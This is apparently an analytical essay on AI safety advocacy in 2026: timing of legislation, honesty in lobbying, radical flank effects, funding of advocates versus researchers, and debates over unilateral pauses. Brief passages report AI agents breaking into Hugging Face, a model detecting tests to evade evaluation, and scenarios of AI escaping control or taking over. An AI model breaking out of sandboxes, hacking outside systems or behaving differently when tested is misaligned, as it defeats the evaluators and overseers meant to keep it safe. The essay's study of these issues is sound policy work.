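The argument that advocates missed a window rests on September, when the problem was in the news, several proposals were available, OpenAI was asking for a law, and the Senate's majority leader was negotiating one. A finished text that both parties already accepted might have got through a committee. But Johnson would still have had to allow a vote and Trump would have had to sign it, and both had just said they saw no need for regulation. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposals were in place, but the political conditions were missing. Better preparation would probably have led to a Senate bill but not to a law.

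The election supplied some of that politics, because Democrats will from January control what Congress debates. That prospect has already affected one bill, as Trahan's rewrite shows. Voters were angry about data centres and the cost of living, and Democrats would probably have won without the break-in, so their win isn't evidence that the break-in opened the window. The incident gave the incoming majority examples and draft bills for a subject it had other reasons to take up.

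Some advocates think the real opening hasn't come. They expect at least one larger shock, which one of them compared to the crash of 1929 or Pearl Harbor. This view is hard to test, because any failure can be explained by saying the opening hadn't come yet. The example of 1929 also supports the case for the election, since the New Deal came more than three years after the crash, once voters had replaced the president.

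The evidence so far suggests that the break-in made stronger AI rules a respectable subject in Congress, and the election will give supporters of those rules control of the agenda from January. But Trump can still veto a bill. A federal law could pass in 2027 if he changes his mind, as he partly did about testing models, or if enough Republicans vote to override him because they fear their voters more than they fear him.

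## Honesty and political effectiveness

The senators who took up AI safety in September 2026 were responding partly to a researcher who said AI could kill everyone. In the summer of 2025, more than 130 groups had asked the Senate to drop its ban on state AI laws without mentioning catastrophe. Advocates disagree about which approach works better, and some think leaving out catastrophe is dishonest.

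Suppose an advocate believes AI could well cause human extinction. She has half an hour with a legislator whose main interest in AI is protecting children from chatbots. She wants his vote for a bill that would make developers test their models before release and report serious incidents. The tests would cover harm to children as well as loss of control, so each has a reason to want the bill.

### Five different acts

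People who argue about honesty in advocacy often treat these five acts as if they were the same.

| Act | What she does in the meeting | What he may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a falsehood | He asks whether she fears extinction, and she says no | That she doesn't fear it |
| Hiding her main reason | She talks only about children and changes the subject when he mentions other dangers | That child safety is why she came |
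| Stressing one true reason | She says extinction worries her most, then spends most of the time on children | Nothing, if he was listening |
| Asking for less than she wants | She wants a ban on superintelligence but asks for the testing bill | That the bill would satisfy her, unless she says it wouldn't |
| Misstating her confidence | She puts the risk at 30 per cent but calls it remote, or certain | That she is less worried than she is, or more |

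Only the first is a lie in the ordinary sense. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, by Leahy and "Gabe" (Gabriel Alfour, who later designed ControlAI's campaign), argues that hiding your beliefs is also lying if it predictably leads people to believe something false. A commenter replied that most people wouldn't call this lying, and that the word makes silence sound worse than it is. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour reports another objection, that if "lies of omission" were really lies, nobody would need to add "of omission".

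Some academics also think dishonesty goes beyond lying. In research described by Chicago Booth, Huppert and Levine define it as communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs, which can include misleading people and dodging questions. The philosophers Howard and Laskowski argue that acting honestly means following the rules that others trust you to follow, according to the University of Maryland's *Nick in Political Philosophy* (2026).

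On that view, the advocate's role matters. If she introduces herself as a campaigner, the legislator knows she has been selective in her arguments. If she briefs him on the dangers of AI as a neutral expert, he trusts her to include the danger she considers worst. In either case, a rough check is whether he would feel misled if he read her organisation's website afterwards.

It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether someone is hiding a belief or is unsure. At a Senate hearing, Senator Peters asked witnesses about "apocalyptic" risks from AI, and Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, said he didn't know. One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay thought Matheny was unsure only about how soon advanced AI would arrive. Another thought he had avoided the question, because two other witnesses had just played down such risks and he didn't contradict them. If Matheny did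 take the danger seriously, he could have said that he couldn't give a probability but found the concern credible.

### The case for candour

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks advocates underestimate politicians. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest guest suggested that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official was much more worried that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and thought this could start within three years.

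Soares also thinks a mild request makes a grave warning look suspicious. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, to be much more explicit about extinction. He later noticed Ted Cruz describing AI regulation as a handicap against China, and JD Vance saying that it would protect the biggest companies. Soares argues that politicians assumed advocates had some other motive, because people who expected everyone to die wouldn't ask for annual safety reports. He understates the bill's scope, since it would also have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but politicians might have overlooked that too.

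Leahy and Alfour add that silence hurts other advocates. When they called for a halt to the development of human-level AI, people kept telling them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. Many in that community had publicly endorsed "responsible scaling policies", in which companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable. Leahy and Alfour say that many of these people privately thought development should stop, and that their silence made those who said so publicly look extreme.

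Candour also keeps an advocate's story consistent. A politician who learns that an advocate told another party something different will stop trusting her, so García Martínez warns advocates not to make arguments that others can't repeat.

Campaigning on issues other than extinction may not even bring in recruits. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an organiser describes spending about a year at PauseAI rethinking this approach. The organiser had expected people who joined over other concerns to start worrying about extinction later. PauseAI got its material shared in a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, but nobody responded. This was one attempt with one group, and in Social Change Lab's experiment other harms made people far more willing to act than extinction did. However, people who say in a survey that they are willing to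 act may not go on to join a group.

Advocates can follow Soares's advice without being rude. He suggests telling a senator that he doesn't have to agree, stating the belief plainly, offering to explain it, and meanwhile working together where their interests overlap. The advocate in the example could do this in a minute and then talk about children, which would be the third act in the table, not the second. Soares would probably still want her to spend more of the half hour on extinction, because he thinks other topics use up time and confuse people about what the problem is.

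### The case for selective emphasis

A legislator who works on child safety knows the subject, has colleagues who care about it and can act on it soon, so an advocate who spends most of the meeting on it is using the legislator's time well. If the bill really would protect children, she also meets Whittlestone's condition that the second benefit be genuine.

Modest requests can be sincere too. One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay said that if he ran the United States, he would slow AI development considerably. But because countries weren't coordinating well, he would mostly want safety standards similar to the company policies the essay attacked. Another was happy to say publicly that AI might cause a catastrophe, but didn't think governments would design a good pause. He thought climate scientists had helped their cause by warning about the danger, and that pressure on them to endorse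 ending economic growth had hurt it.

The essay had accused the researcher Paul Christiano of the "loudest silence". He replied that he had never hidden his views, and that he often said the risk would be lower if developers could agree to build AI later and more slowly. Leahy and Alfour seem to have mistaken some disagreement for concealment. If the advocate in the example thinks the testing bill is better than a ban, she isn't hiding anything by asking for it. If she wants both, she can call the bill a first step.

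Strong claims may also lose votes. One of SB 1047's drafters thought the bill was slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have passed. Another critic of Soares asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger version, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against the bill surely wouldn't have. Soares recalls expecting his version to be less likely to pass but to do more for the public debate, so he and his critics partly disagreed about what the bill was for.

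SB 53, a later California bill that required much less, became law, which supports the drafters on the narrower question of how to pass a law. Its success shows that asking for less can work. But the bill openly defined catastrophic risk, so its success doesn't show that advocates need to hide their reasons.

Defenders of candour reasonably reply that many advocates who fear losing access by speaking frankly have never tried it. Soares suspects that these advocates confuse their own discomfort with the listener's reaction. If an advocate mentions extinction with an embarrassed laugh, the legislator may be reacting to the laugh rather than to the warning itself.

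The best reply from those who defend playing down some of their reasons is that politicians are used to bills whose supporters want different things. Politicians judge a bill mainly by what it would do, and don't necessarily become suspicious when a supporter has a further reason for wanting it. This is a good defence of not emphasising a reason, but a poor one of denying it when asked.

Both camps have trouble living up to their principles. In 2023, critics complained that ControlAI's website didn't say who was behind its campaign against responsible scaling policies. The site then listed Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Leahy's company Conjecture, as director. Alfour has since acknowledged that ControlAI began with short campaigns on several subjects, including deepfakes, partly to attract funding.

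*The current bottleneck is political will*, by the head of a French think tank, describes about ten groups that privately worried about catastrophe but sent an international consultation a joint text that named no specific risk. They feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would stop reading. The think tank refused to sign and sent its own submission. It had previously removed the page on AI risks from its website to look more institutional, which its head now considers a mistake.

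### When concealment stops paying

A small model can show what the practical choice depends on. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration.

Suppose the advocate plans ten meetings, the first with this legislator and nine with his colleagues. If she says openly that she is worried about extinction, each meeting has a 30 per cent chance of winning a vote. If she hides this worry, the chance is 40 per cent, but with probability *d* the legislator discovers it after the first meeting and warns the others, and the remaining nine meetings fail.

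- **Candour:** 10 × 0.3 = 3 expected votes
- **Concealment:** 0.4 + 9 × 0.4 × (1 − *d*) = 4 − 3.6*d* expected votes

Candour wins more votes than concealment when *d* is above about 28 per cent, and fewer when it is below. The next table shows how this threshold changes if candour loses more or fewer votes at each meeting, with concealment still at 40 per cent.

| Chance of success when candid | Tipping point with 2 meetings | Tipping point with 10 meetings |
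|---|---|---|
| 36% | 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 50% | 28% |
| 20% | 100% | 56% |

With only one meeting, concealment is always the better choice, because there are no later meetings for discovery to harm. An organisation that expects to work with a parliament for years has much more to lose. If the concealment could be discovered after any of the ten meetings, rather than only after the first, a risk of about 7 per cent each time would be enough to make candour the better choice in the 30 per cent case.

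The damage can also spread to other groups, as Leahy and Alfour warn. If discovery also ruined five meetings that other advocates had planned, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, the tipping point would fall from 28 per cent to about 20 per cent.

A vote won candidly may also be worth more than one won by concealment. A legislator who understands the danger might defend the bill's loss-of-control tests when someone tries to remove them, while one who cares only about children might trade them away. If the candid vote is worth a third more, candour does as well as concealment even when there is no risk of discovery.

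As a third option, the advocate could mention extinction briefly and then concentrate on children. If this gave her a 38 per cent chance of success at each meeting, it would be better than concealment whenever the risk of discovery was above about 6 per cent. The real risk is probably higher, because most campaign groups publish their views and an aide can find them in minutes.

The model leaves out the risk that a legislator who thinks a candid advocate is a crank might also warn his colleagues about her. It also treats honesty only as a tactic. Leahy and Alfour think people should be honest about grave matters even when they believe honesty makes catastrophe more likely, so no tipping point would change their minds.

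### What experiments can and can't tell advocates

Nobody has measured how much influence advocates lose with real legislators by being candid. The closest evidence comes from three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public, which Hoes and Gilardi published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

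Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, and the headlines about catastrophe didn't make them worry less about immediate harms. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. If the advocate in the example mentions extinction, the legislator probably won't care less about children.

The result doesn't rule out competition for legislators' time. People can worry about superintelligence and chatbots at once, but a committee can't spend the same afternoon on both. Reading a few headlines is also very different from having a half-hour conversation, and being worried is different from voting for a bill.

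It is also compatible with Social Change Lab's finding that warnings about extinction did the least to make British adults willing to act. A warning can make people more anxious without giving them anything they want to do about it. Neither finding shows whether the legislator will think less of the advocate, the kind of backfire she has most reason to fear.

An organisation could test whether mentioning extinction in the first meeting affects its success with legislators by choosing at random which of them hear about it then. To reliably detect a difference between success rates of 30 and 40 per cent, it would need about 700 legislators, half in each group, which is more than the 650 members of the House of Commons. A smaller trial could detect only a much larger effect.

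Without such a trial, advocates rely on their own experience, which is a biased sample. ControlAI's signature rate covers only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting. ControlAI also didn't offer a milder statement to a comparable group, so it can't know whether the word "extinction" reduced its support.

García Martínez also says she needs much more evidence to change a message she cares deeply about than to change a minor one. That helped her ignore the staff and MPs who wrongly predicted that nobody would sign a statement mentioning extinction. It would also make her slow to notice if the message were doing harm.

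Soares is unusually open about the gaps in his evidence, which is mostly advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified support and one said he had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised it privately would do so publicly. Soares and Yudkowsky tried to keep a table of everyone they approached, but it "quickly devolved into chaos". Retired officials also risk less by endorsing a book than legislators do by voting for a bill.

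Cautious advocates are also biased, because they know how many meetings they got by avoiding the subject but not how many they would have got by raising it. One of SB 1047's drafters was surprised enough by the endorsements to start doubting their own sense of what politicians would accept. They also pointed out that candour might work in 2025 even if it didn't work in 2023.

### Warning of a disaster that may not come

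Advocates find it hardest to express the right level of confidence when a warning includes a date. Suppose an advocate meets a legislator in December 2026 and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause a mass-casualty disaster in 2027. She will probably have to face the same legislator in January 2028 after a year without such a disaster.

Suppose an advocate tells an official that there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious AI incident within a year, while a sceptic puts the chance at 1 per cent. The official thinks each is equally likely to be right, and the year passes without an incident. That outcome was 90 per cent likely if the advocate was right and 99 per cent likely if the sceptic was. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update beliefs on evidence, his confidence in her should fall only from 50 to about 48 per cent. If she had claimed a 90 per cent chance to get his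 attention, it should fall to about 9 per cent.

Few legislators will work out the probabilities themselves. A legislator may remember only that an advocate warned about a disaster in 2027 and none happened. At their first meeting, she should therefore tell him that she expects the year to pass without one, and leave him a note with the probability on it. She can also explain that a quiet year wouldn't settle the matter, because a 10 per cent risk every year adds up to about 41 per cent over five years.

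An advocate who thinks AI has a ten per cent chance of causing a catastrophe is both more honest and more alarming if she gives that number than if she calls the risk tiny. It may seem safer to argue that even a tiny risk deserves attention because the consequences would be so bad. Soares objects to this argument from anyone who thinks the danger is substantial, because it misstates what they believe. Commenters on his essay point out that people hear it all the time and have learned to ignore it.

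Advocates can also sound less sure than they are. Soares thinks some of them are so used to arguing about whether the chance of doom is 25 or 90 per cent that they give politicians a vague answer, even though both camps consider the race to superintelligence reckless. He thinks they should start with that shared judgement. Another participant replied that someone who puts the chance at 25 per cent can't honestly just say "this should stop", because some ways of stopping could make things worse. An advocate can respect both points by saying the race is reckless and then naming the measure she supports.

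Nobody would be around to see a forecast of extinction confirmed, so advocates have to earn credibility with smaller predictions. The head of the French think tank suggests that they publicly register specific predictions and track those of sceptics as well. The advocate might write down a 60 per cent chance that another AI agent will break out of a test and into an outside company's systems by the end of 2027. She would have to publicise her misses as well as her hits, and lower her estimates if too many predictions failed.

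She should be careful with scenarios for the same reason. *AI 2027*, which Vance has read, describes in detail how AI could escape human control. It presents only one possible course of events, but the year in its title makes it easy to treat as a prediction. An advocate who uses it as her main warning may share the blame if events move more slowly. Leicht thinks advocates lost some trust in a similar way through the early warnings about biological weapons.

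The advocate's choice of policy matters as much as how she words the warning. The testing bill would still protect children if 2027 passed without a disaster, so the legislator wouldn't have to regret his vote. A pause on AI development is harder to defend after a year without a disaster because the losses it causes keep growing, and she would need to say in advance what evidence would end it. Even a successful law can make the warning look like a false alarm, since nobody sees the disaster the law prevented. The bill's incident reports would help by giving the legislator a record of near misses, or showing him that there had been few.

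## How the strategies help and hinder one another

An advocate who accepts a weak bill can make it harder for others to pass a stronger one. California's SB 53, for instance, gave Governor Hochul a milder text to replace New York's tougher bill.

One group's work can also help another's succeed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, credits the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with convincing Representative Greg Casar that AI could wipe out humanity. So Casar was ready to act when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and that September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Publicity can also make lawmakers want a briefing, but someone has to be ready to give it. Nate Soares, the book's co-author, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but when he went to see one representative after the resignation,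 about six came through the room with urgent questions.

### Radical tactics and radical aims

Advocates who negotiate with officials often worry that protesters will discredit them. Protesters reply that they make the negotiators look reasonable. When a movement's radical wing raises or lowers support for its moderate wing, sociologists call it a radical flank effect.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate, that tested this with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate group, always described in the same way, and another group in the same movement. The researchers varied how radical the other group's aims were and whether its tactics were ordinary or as extreme as property destruction.

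When the other group used radical tactics, the moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, so participants identified with it more and its support grew. Radical aims didn't have this effect.

Most AI safety groups with radical aims use ordinary tactics. ControlAI, MIRI and PauseAI want to ban superintelligence or halt frontier development, but they use lawful means. Stop AI, which uses blockades, is closer to the radical group in the experiments. The results therefore give little support to the hope that demanding a ban will make a reporting law look moderate.

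That hope could still be right about legislators, who compare bills rather than groups. OpenAI fought SB 1047 and later supported a milder bill in Illinois, as one would expect if the first bill had made the second look reasonable. But two years had passed, and the company had other reasons to want state laws to match.

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London for a week. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed the same people before and after. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. This is some evidence that radical protest can increase support for moderate groups, but the study didn't assign people at random to hear about the protest, so something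 else may explain the link.

A moderate group can gain from radical tactics while its cause loses, since other experiments have found that extreme protest reduces support for the movement that uses it. Even if support for the group grows, legislators may not pass the law it wants. The AI experiments by Social Change Lab and by Hoes and Gilardi don't settle whether radical tactics help or hurt, because they varied what people read about AI, not how campaigners behaved. Researchers could test this directly by describing a think tank that wants incident reporting to legislators' staff, randomly adding a paragraph about a legal march or a blockade, and asking the staff whether they would meet the think tank.

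### Researchers or advocates

Groups also compete for money and staff. Jason Green-Lowe, whose Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 for lack of funds, argued that year that donors were wrong to favor governance research over advocacy. He thought the field already understood the main problem, which is that AI companies keep much of the profit from releasing a model early while the public bears much of the harm if it proves dangerous. He argued that solving it would take political effort more than further study, so most people in AI governance should be advocates, with researchers supporting them. He did not object to technical safety research, which he expected companies to adopt voluntarily.

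In 2026, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* took up Green-Lowe's argument and gave a ratio of about 3.6 researchers to each advocate in American AI governance. The figure comes from his 2025 count of 202.5 full-time research posts and 55.75 in advocacy. He had an interest in the result, and such a count depends on how one classifies people who do both jobs.

The essay recommends at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. If total staff stayed the same, equal numbers would require moving about 73 people from research to advocacy, and a three-to-one ratio would require moving about 138. Funders could also reach equal numbers by hiring about 147 new advocates without moving any researchers.

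The ratio can't show that the balance is wrong, since ten good researchers might need only one person to present their work. The stronger evidence is that good ideas go unused. The essay cites SaferAI's ratings of companies' risk management, in which the highest score was 35 per cent. A company that combined the industry's best existing practices would have scored 59 per cent. According to the essay, about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, but only about three had pushed for safety at some personal sacrifice.

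The essay uses estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, to show how much politics could matter. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if the world stays roughly as careless as it is now. For a strong international slowdown, he first estimated 7 per cent, then 19. These are one researcher's judgements, but even by the later estimate, a slowdown would cut the risk by more than half.

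Critics reply that the ideas aren't ready. One commenter worried that tests designed for today's models wouldn't work on models that keep learning after release, so advocates might spend years winning the wrong rules. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, thinks early laws could lock in bad policy. Green-Lowe had answered that nobody needs to find the best law first, because almost any rule that made a company's boss consult an insurer, an auditor or a regulator before releasing a billion-dollar model would be better than none. The essay adds that compulsory tests and incident reports would show when current methods stop working. The weight one gives Ball's objection depends mostly on how dangerous one expects the next few years to be.

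Another objection is that advocacy can backfire. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that people who learn about the danger without hearing a concrete proposal may respond by racing, or by founding another AI company as OpenAI's founders did. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks her colleagues exaggerate these dangers. In her view, bad regulation would mostly slow AI by accident, which would do far less harm than failing to stop a dangerous system. But a rule that covered only companies that openly say they are building superintelligence could hold back those with safety teams and miss a rival that claims to be making ordinary software.

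The results of advocacy are also hard to measure. The essay cites research by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes very slightly, by about 0.08 standard deviations. It concludes that politicians need to hear the case repeatedly, from independent people. A sceptical funder could use the same finding to argue that changing minds is expensive. It would help to count the members of Congress who discuss the danger, a number the essay says has doubled roughly every five and a half months, but the count can't show which group, if any, deserves the credit.

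Lawmakers suddenly wanted briefings in autumn 2026, which supports the case for more advocates. But the Senate talks also needed a text that both parties could accept before the elections, so people who could draft a bill and negotiate changes may have been scarcer than either researchers or campaigners. Neither side of this argument describes that shortage well. Research can also help advocates directly. The essay's writer uses one experiment in all his presentations to policymakers because it shows that frontier models can behave dangerously.

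### Should careful developers stop alone?

Coxon's resignation encouraged calls for other employees to quit and for their companies to stop. That autumn Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, attacked these calls in a post called "Against SURA". SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".

Alignment is the problem of getting AI to act as people intend. Under SURA, as defined in the post and quoted by Mowshowitz, companies that take alignment seriously must stop developing AI, their employees must quit, and countries that share the concern must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect everyone else to continue. Alexander complains that this leaves "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

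He calls a general pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Plan A is the best outcome, and people should work for it, but it probably won't happen.
2. Humanity's chances in a continuing race depend on the companies that take alignment seriously.
3. Calls to stop alone ask those companies and their most worried employees to leave the race.
4. If they leave and the others continue, less careful companies will build superintelligence.
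5. The calls therefore sacrifice the likelier route to safety for a small improvement in the chance of a pause, if they improve it at all.

Under Plan C, as Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the careful companies race to get as far ahead as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into alignment. They release the result at the last possible moment before less careful rivals catch up.

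This isn't Alexander's first choice. In a reply to Buterin that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he says he would prefer a mutual pause that included governments and, failing that, a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that those companies might not agree on one.

Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a pause is unlikely. He also agrees that much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C, and considers this Alexander's strongest point. He accepts that the plan would suffer if every careful company and employee stopped, but he doubts that one resignation has the same effect, and he expects that reasonable calls to stop would help even Plan C on balance.

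| Question | Alexander | Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|
| Can companies solve alignment during a race? | A very good version of Plan C would work more than 90 per cent of the time, though he expects a worse one | Highly uncertain, and companies may be too careless to carry out a workable plan |
| Does the race become more dangerous if careful people leave? | Yes | Yes if they all leave, but unclear for one person or company |
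| Do calls to stop make a general pause more likely? | They may make it less likely | Yes |

The evidence on resignations favours Mowshowitz on publicity. In Blue Rose Research's surveys, AI rose from 29th of 39 issues in June to 22nd soon after Coxon left. Within days, Anthropic promised to let in outside evaluators, which would make a continuing race slightly safer. But nobody has shown that the resignation caused the promise, and no general pause followed.

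A company that stopped unilaterally would be taking a much bigger gamble. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) explains that each week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers. She points out that OpenAI's safety framework allows it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. There is little sign that companies would also follow a rival that showed restraint.

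Rodriguez also gives a reason to doubt Plan C, in which the leading company holds back its best model until the last moment. Outside testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether its model Astra was safe, partly because Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. OpenAI released it anyway, though another company might behave differently.

Greenblatt's estimates can show how much the disagreement about effects matters. They put the takeover risk at 19 per cent with a general pause and 45 per cent without one. Suppose a pause has a 10 per cent chance, and calls for companies to stop alone drive out careful developers, adding five percentage points to the risk if the race continues. The calls would then have to raise the chance of a pause to about 25 per cent to avoid increasing the overall risk. If they added only one point, about 13 per cent would be enough. If they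 made the remaining companies more careful, as Mowshowitz thinks they might, they would be worth making even if they didn't make a pause more likely. The 10 per cent and the added risks are invented, and nobody has good estimates of them.

A different kind of unilateral pause avoids much of the problem. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop training more capable models, move the staff to alignment and existing products, and resume if others don't follow. The company would lose some of its lead but keep its place in the industry. Irving admits that it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following. Alexander's objection also doesn't apply to the conditional pause that Stop The AI Race demanded in July 2026.

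Amodei also argues for staying in the race because a careful company can improve the whole industry by example. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes. That weakens this argument for leading, but Plan C still depends on having a lead to use for alignment work, which a company in second place would not have.

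Part of the dispute is moral, so better estimates wouldn't settle it. Mowshowitz thinks it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, and that "someone else would do it" is no excuse, though he accepts that one might have to do it anyway. Buterin asks what would happen if everyone followed the same rule. A company that races because it trusts itself more than its rivals gives them the same reason to race. He sees little practical difference between Plan C and openly nationalist calls for America to win.

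### Dividing the work

Advocacy groups have come to specialise, though no central body assigns them roles. ControlAI warns legislators bluntly about extinction, Encode works on state bills, the Alliance for Secure AI recruits conservatives, and PauseAI organises protests. Some groups bring in others to say what they won't say themselves. AI Safety Connect, which runs events alongside international AI summits, has introduced researchers who expect catastrophe to officials who might not have met them otherwise.

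This informal arrangement leaves gaps. The essay on political will reports that its writer has often heard that an institution was "already covered", then found that one person had given one talk there in 2023. He knows of fewer than five core AI safety organisations that spend any time on the United Nations.

Groups also disagree about the goal. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* divides the work into getting countries to stop the race and making superintelligence go well if the race continues. Different people can do these jobs at once, but their messages may clash. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd fears that the messages cancel out, because some experts say AI companies must shut down their projects while others say they should work harder on alignment. Someone replied that how great the danger is and whether governments should get involved are separate questions, since a person can think the danger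 very high and still expect government involvement to make it worse. Politicians who hear both messages may not notice the distinction.

Industry lobbyists have an easier task because nearly all of them want less regulation. The essay proposes that safety groups agree on one shared demand, as hundreds of organisations did in the campaign to ban nuclear weapons. More than 200 of the 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI had already called for "red lines", or limits that no developer may cross. But groups may agree only on wording that commits them to nothing, as ten did when they signed a joint text that named no danger. A shared demand would also have to leave each group free to ask for more, or the most cautious member would decide what everyone else could say.

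Shared funders make it harder for groups to specialise. If two groups want to make the same case to the same ministry, a funder may see duplication, but a minister is more likely to believe a case made by two independent people. If the groups share a donor, the minister may wonder how independent they are. In Nebraska, a newspaper treated even a shared law firm as a sign of a hidden campaign.

Advocacy groups also share a reputation, whether or not they work together. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Transformer reports that police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto with the home addresses of other AI executives. The man had apparently posted on PauseAI's public chat server. Within 48 hours, two more people were arrested over a shooting at the same house, reportedly with no connection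 to him. Groups that had never heard of any of these people still had to explain that they opposed violence.

Opponents have a reason to encourage such confusion. In October 2026, as more AI company employees resigned and spoke out, Mowshowitz's *AI #189* described a campaign of personal attacks on anyone connected with AI safety. The main target was effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has paid for much AI safety work. Mowshowitz thinks the attackers wanted people to oppose AI safety because they disliked its supporters. In the radical flank experiments, the moderate group benefited because participants could see that it was different from the radical one. A senator's aide who has come to see a think tank, a hunger striker and an Anthropic donor as one movement would not make that distinction.
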